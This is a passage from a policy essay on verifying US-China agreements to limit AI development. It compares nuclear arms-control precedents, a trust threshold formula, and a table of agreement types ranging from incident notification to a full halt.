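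The Soviet Union wanted to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and to keep its veto. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to open its territory and abandon its own secret bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

Aschenbrenner's proposal to offer China a deal once the United States has a comfortable lead could meet the same resistance, since China would have to accept staying behind. The MIRI draft avoids this by stopping both countries at once and giving each a veto, but the United States would give up its lead and enforcement would be weaker.

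The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, grew out of an offer to help countries with peaceful nuclear technology if they let inspectors check that they weren't using it for weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 built on this bargain. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. The agency now monitors more than 700 sites and has about 1,400 surveillance cameras.

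The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked fairly well, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and Iraq, which did, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

An offer of chips and access to AI models, similar to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology, could persuade many smaller countries to accept limits. That treaty is a poor guide to an agreement between the United States and China, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The START treaty of 1991 is a closer precedent. Washington and Moscow limited their own long-range nuclear weapons and allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years, despite deep mistrust. Limits on AI would be harder to verify, because training runs are harder to count than missiles.

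### How much trust would smaller agreements need?

Governments don't have to choose between a full halt and nothing. How much trust an agreement needs depends largely on what a country would lose if the other side cheated. Suppose a country gains *g* if both sides comply and loses *h* if its rival secretly cheats. It should join if the chance of secret cheating is below

*g*/(*g* + *h*).

A country can accept up to a 91 per cent chance that its rival will cheat if the possible loss is a tenth of the gain, but only up to a 10 per cent chance if the loss is nine times the gain.

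| Agreement | What each side has to check | Loss if the other side cheats | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Whether the other side concealed an incident | Small, since the country is no worse informed than before | Little |
| Shared testing standards | Whether the tested model is the one in use | Small if tests cause little delay | Some |
| Ban on specific uses, such as attacks on hospitals | Who carried out an attack | Limited if the country keeps its defences | Some |
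| Cap on the largest training runs | Large data centres and what they compute | Possibly large | A good deal, less with inspection |
| Full halt | All sizeable clusters, chip production and research | Possibly decisive | A great deal, even with intrusive inspection |

It is hard to verify that labs are following testing standards. Secure hardware can help show that the tested model is the one in use, without revealing its weights. But according to Scher and Thiergart, existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state, and the science of testing is still immature. A lab could also follow the standards for the models it sells but not for a more capable model it uses in its own research.

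A cap on only the largest training runs would be easier to verify than a halt. If the limit were 10²⁷ operations instead of 10²⁴, a violator would need about 16,000 H100s to complete an illegal run in two years, and intelligence services can probably find a site that large. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar compromise in 1974, when they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons instead of banning them. But a violator might divide the work among many small sites, and a cap that did not restrict research would slow AI less each year as training methods improved.
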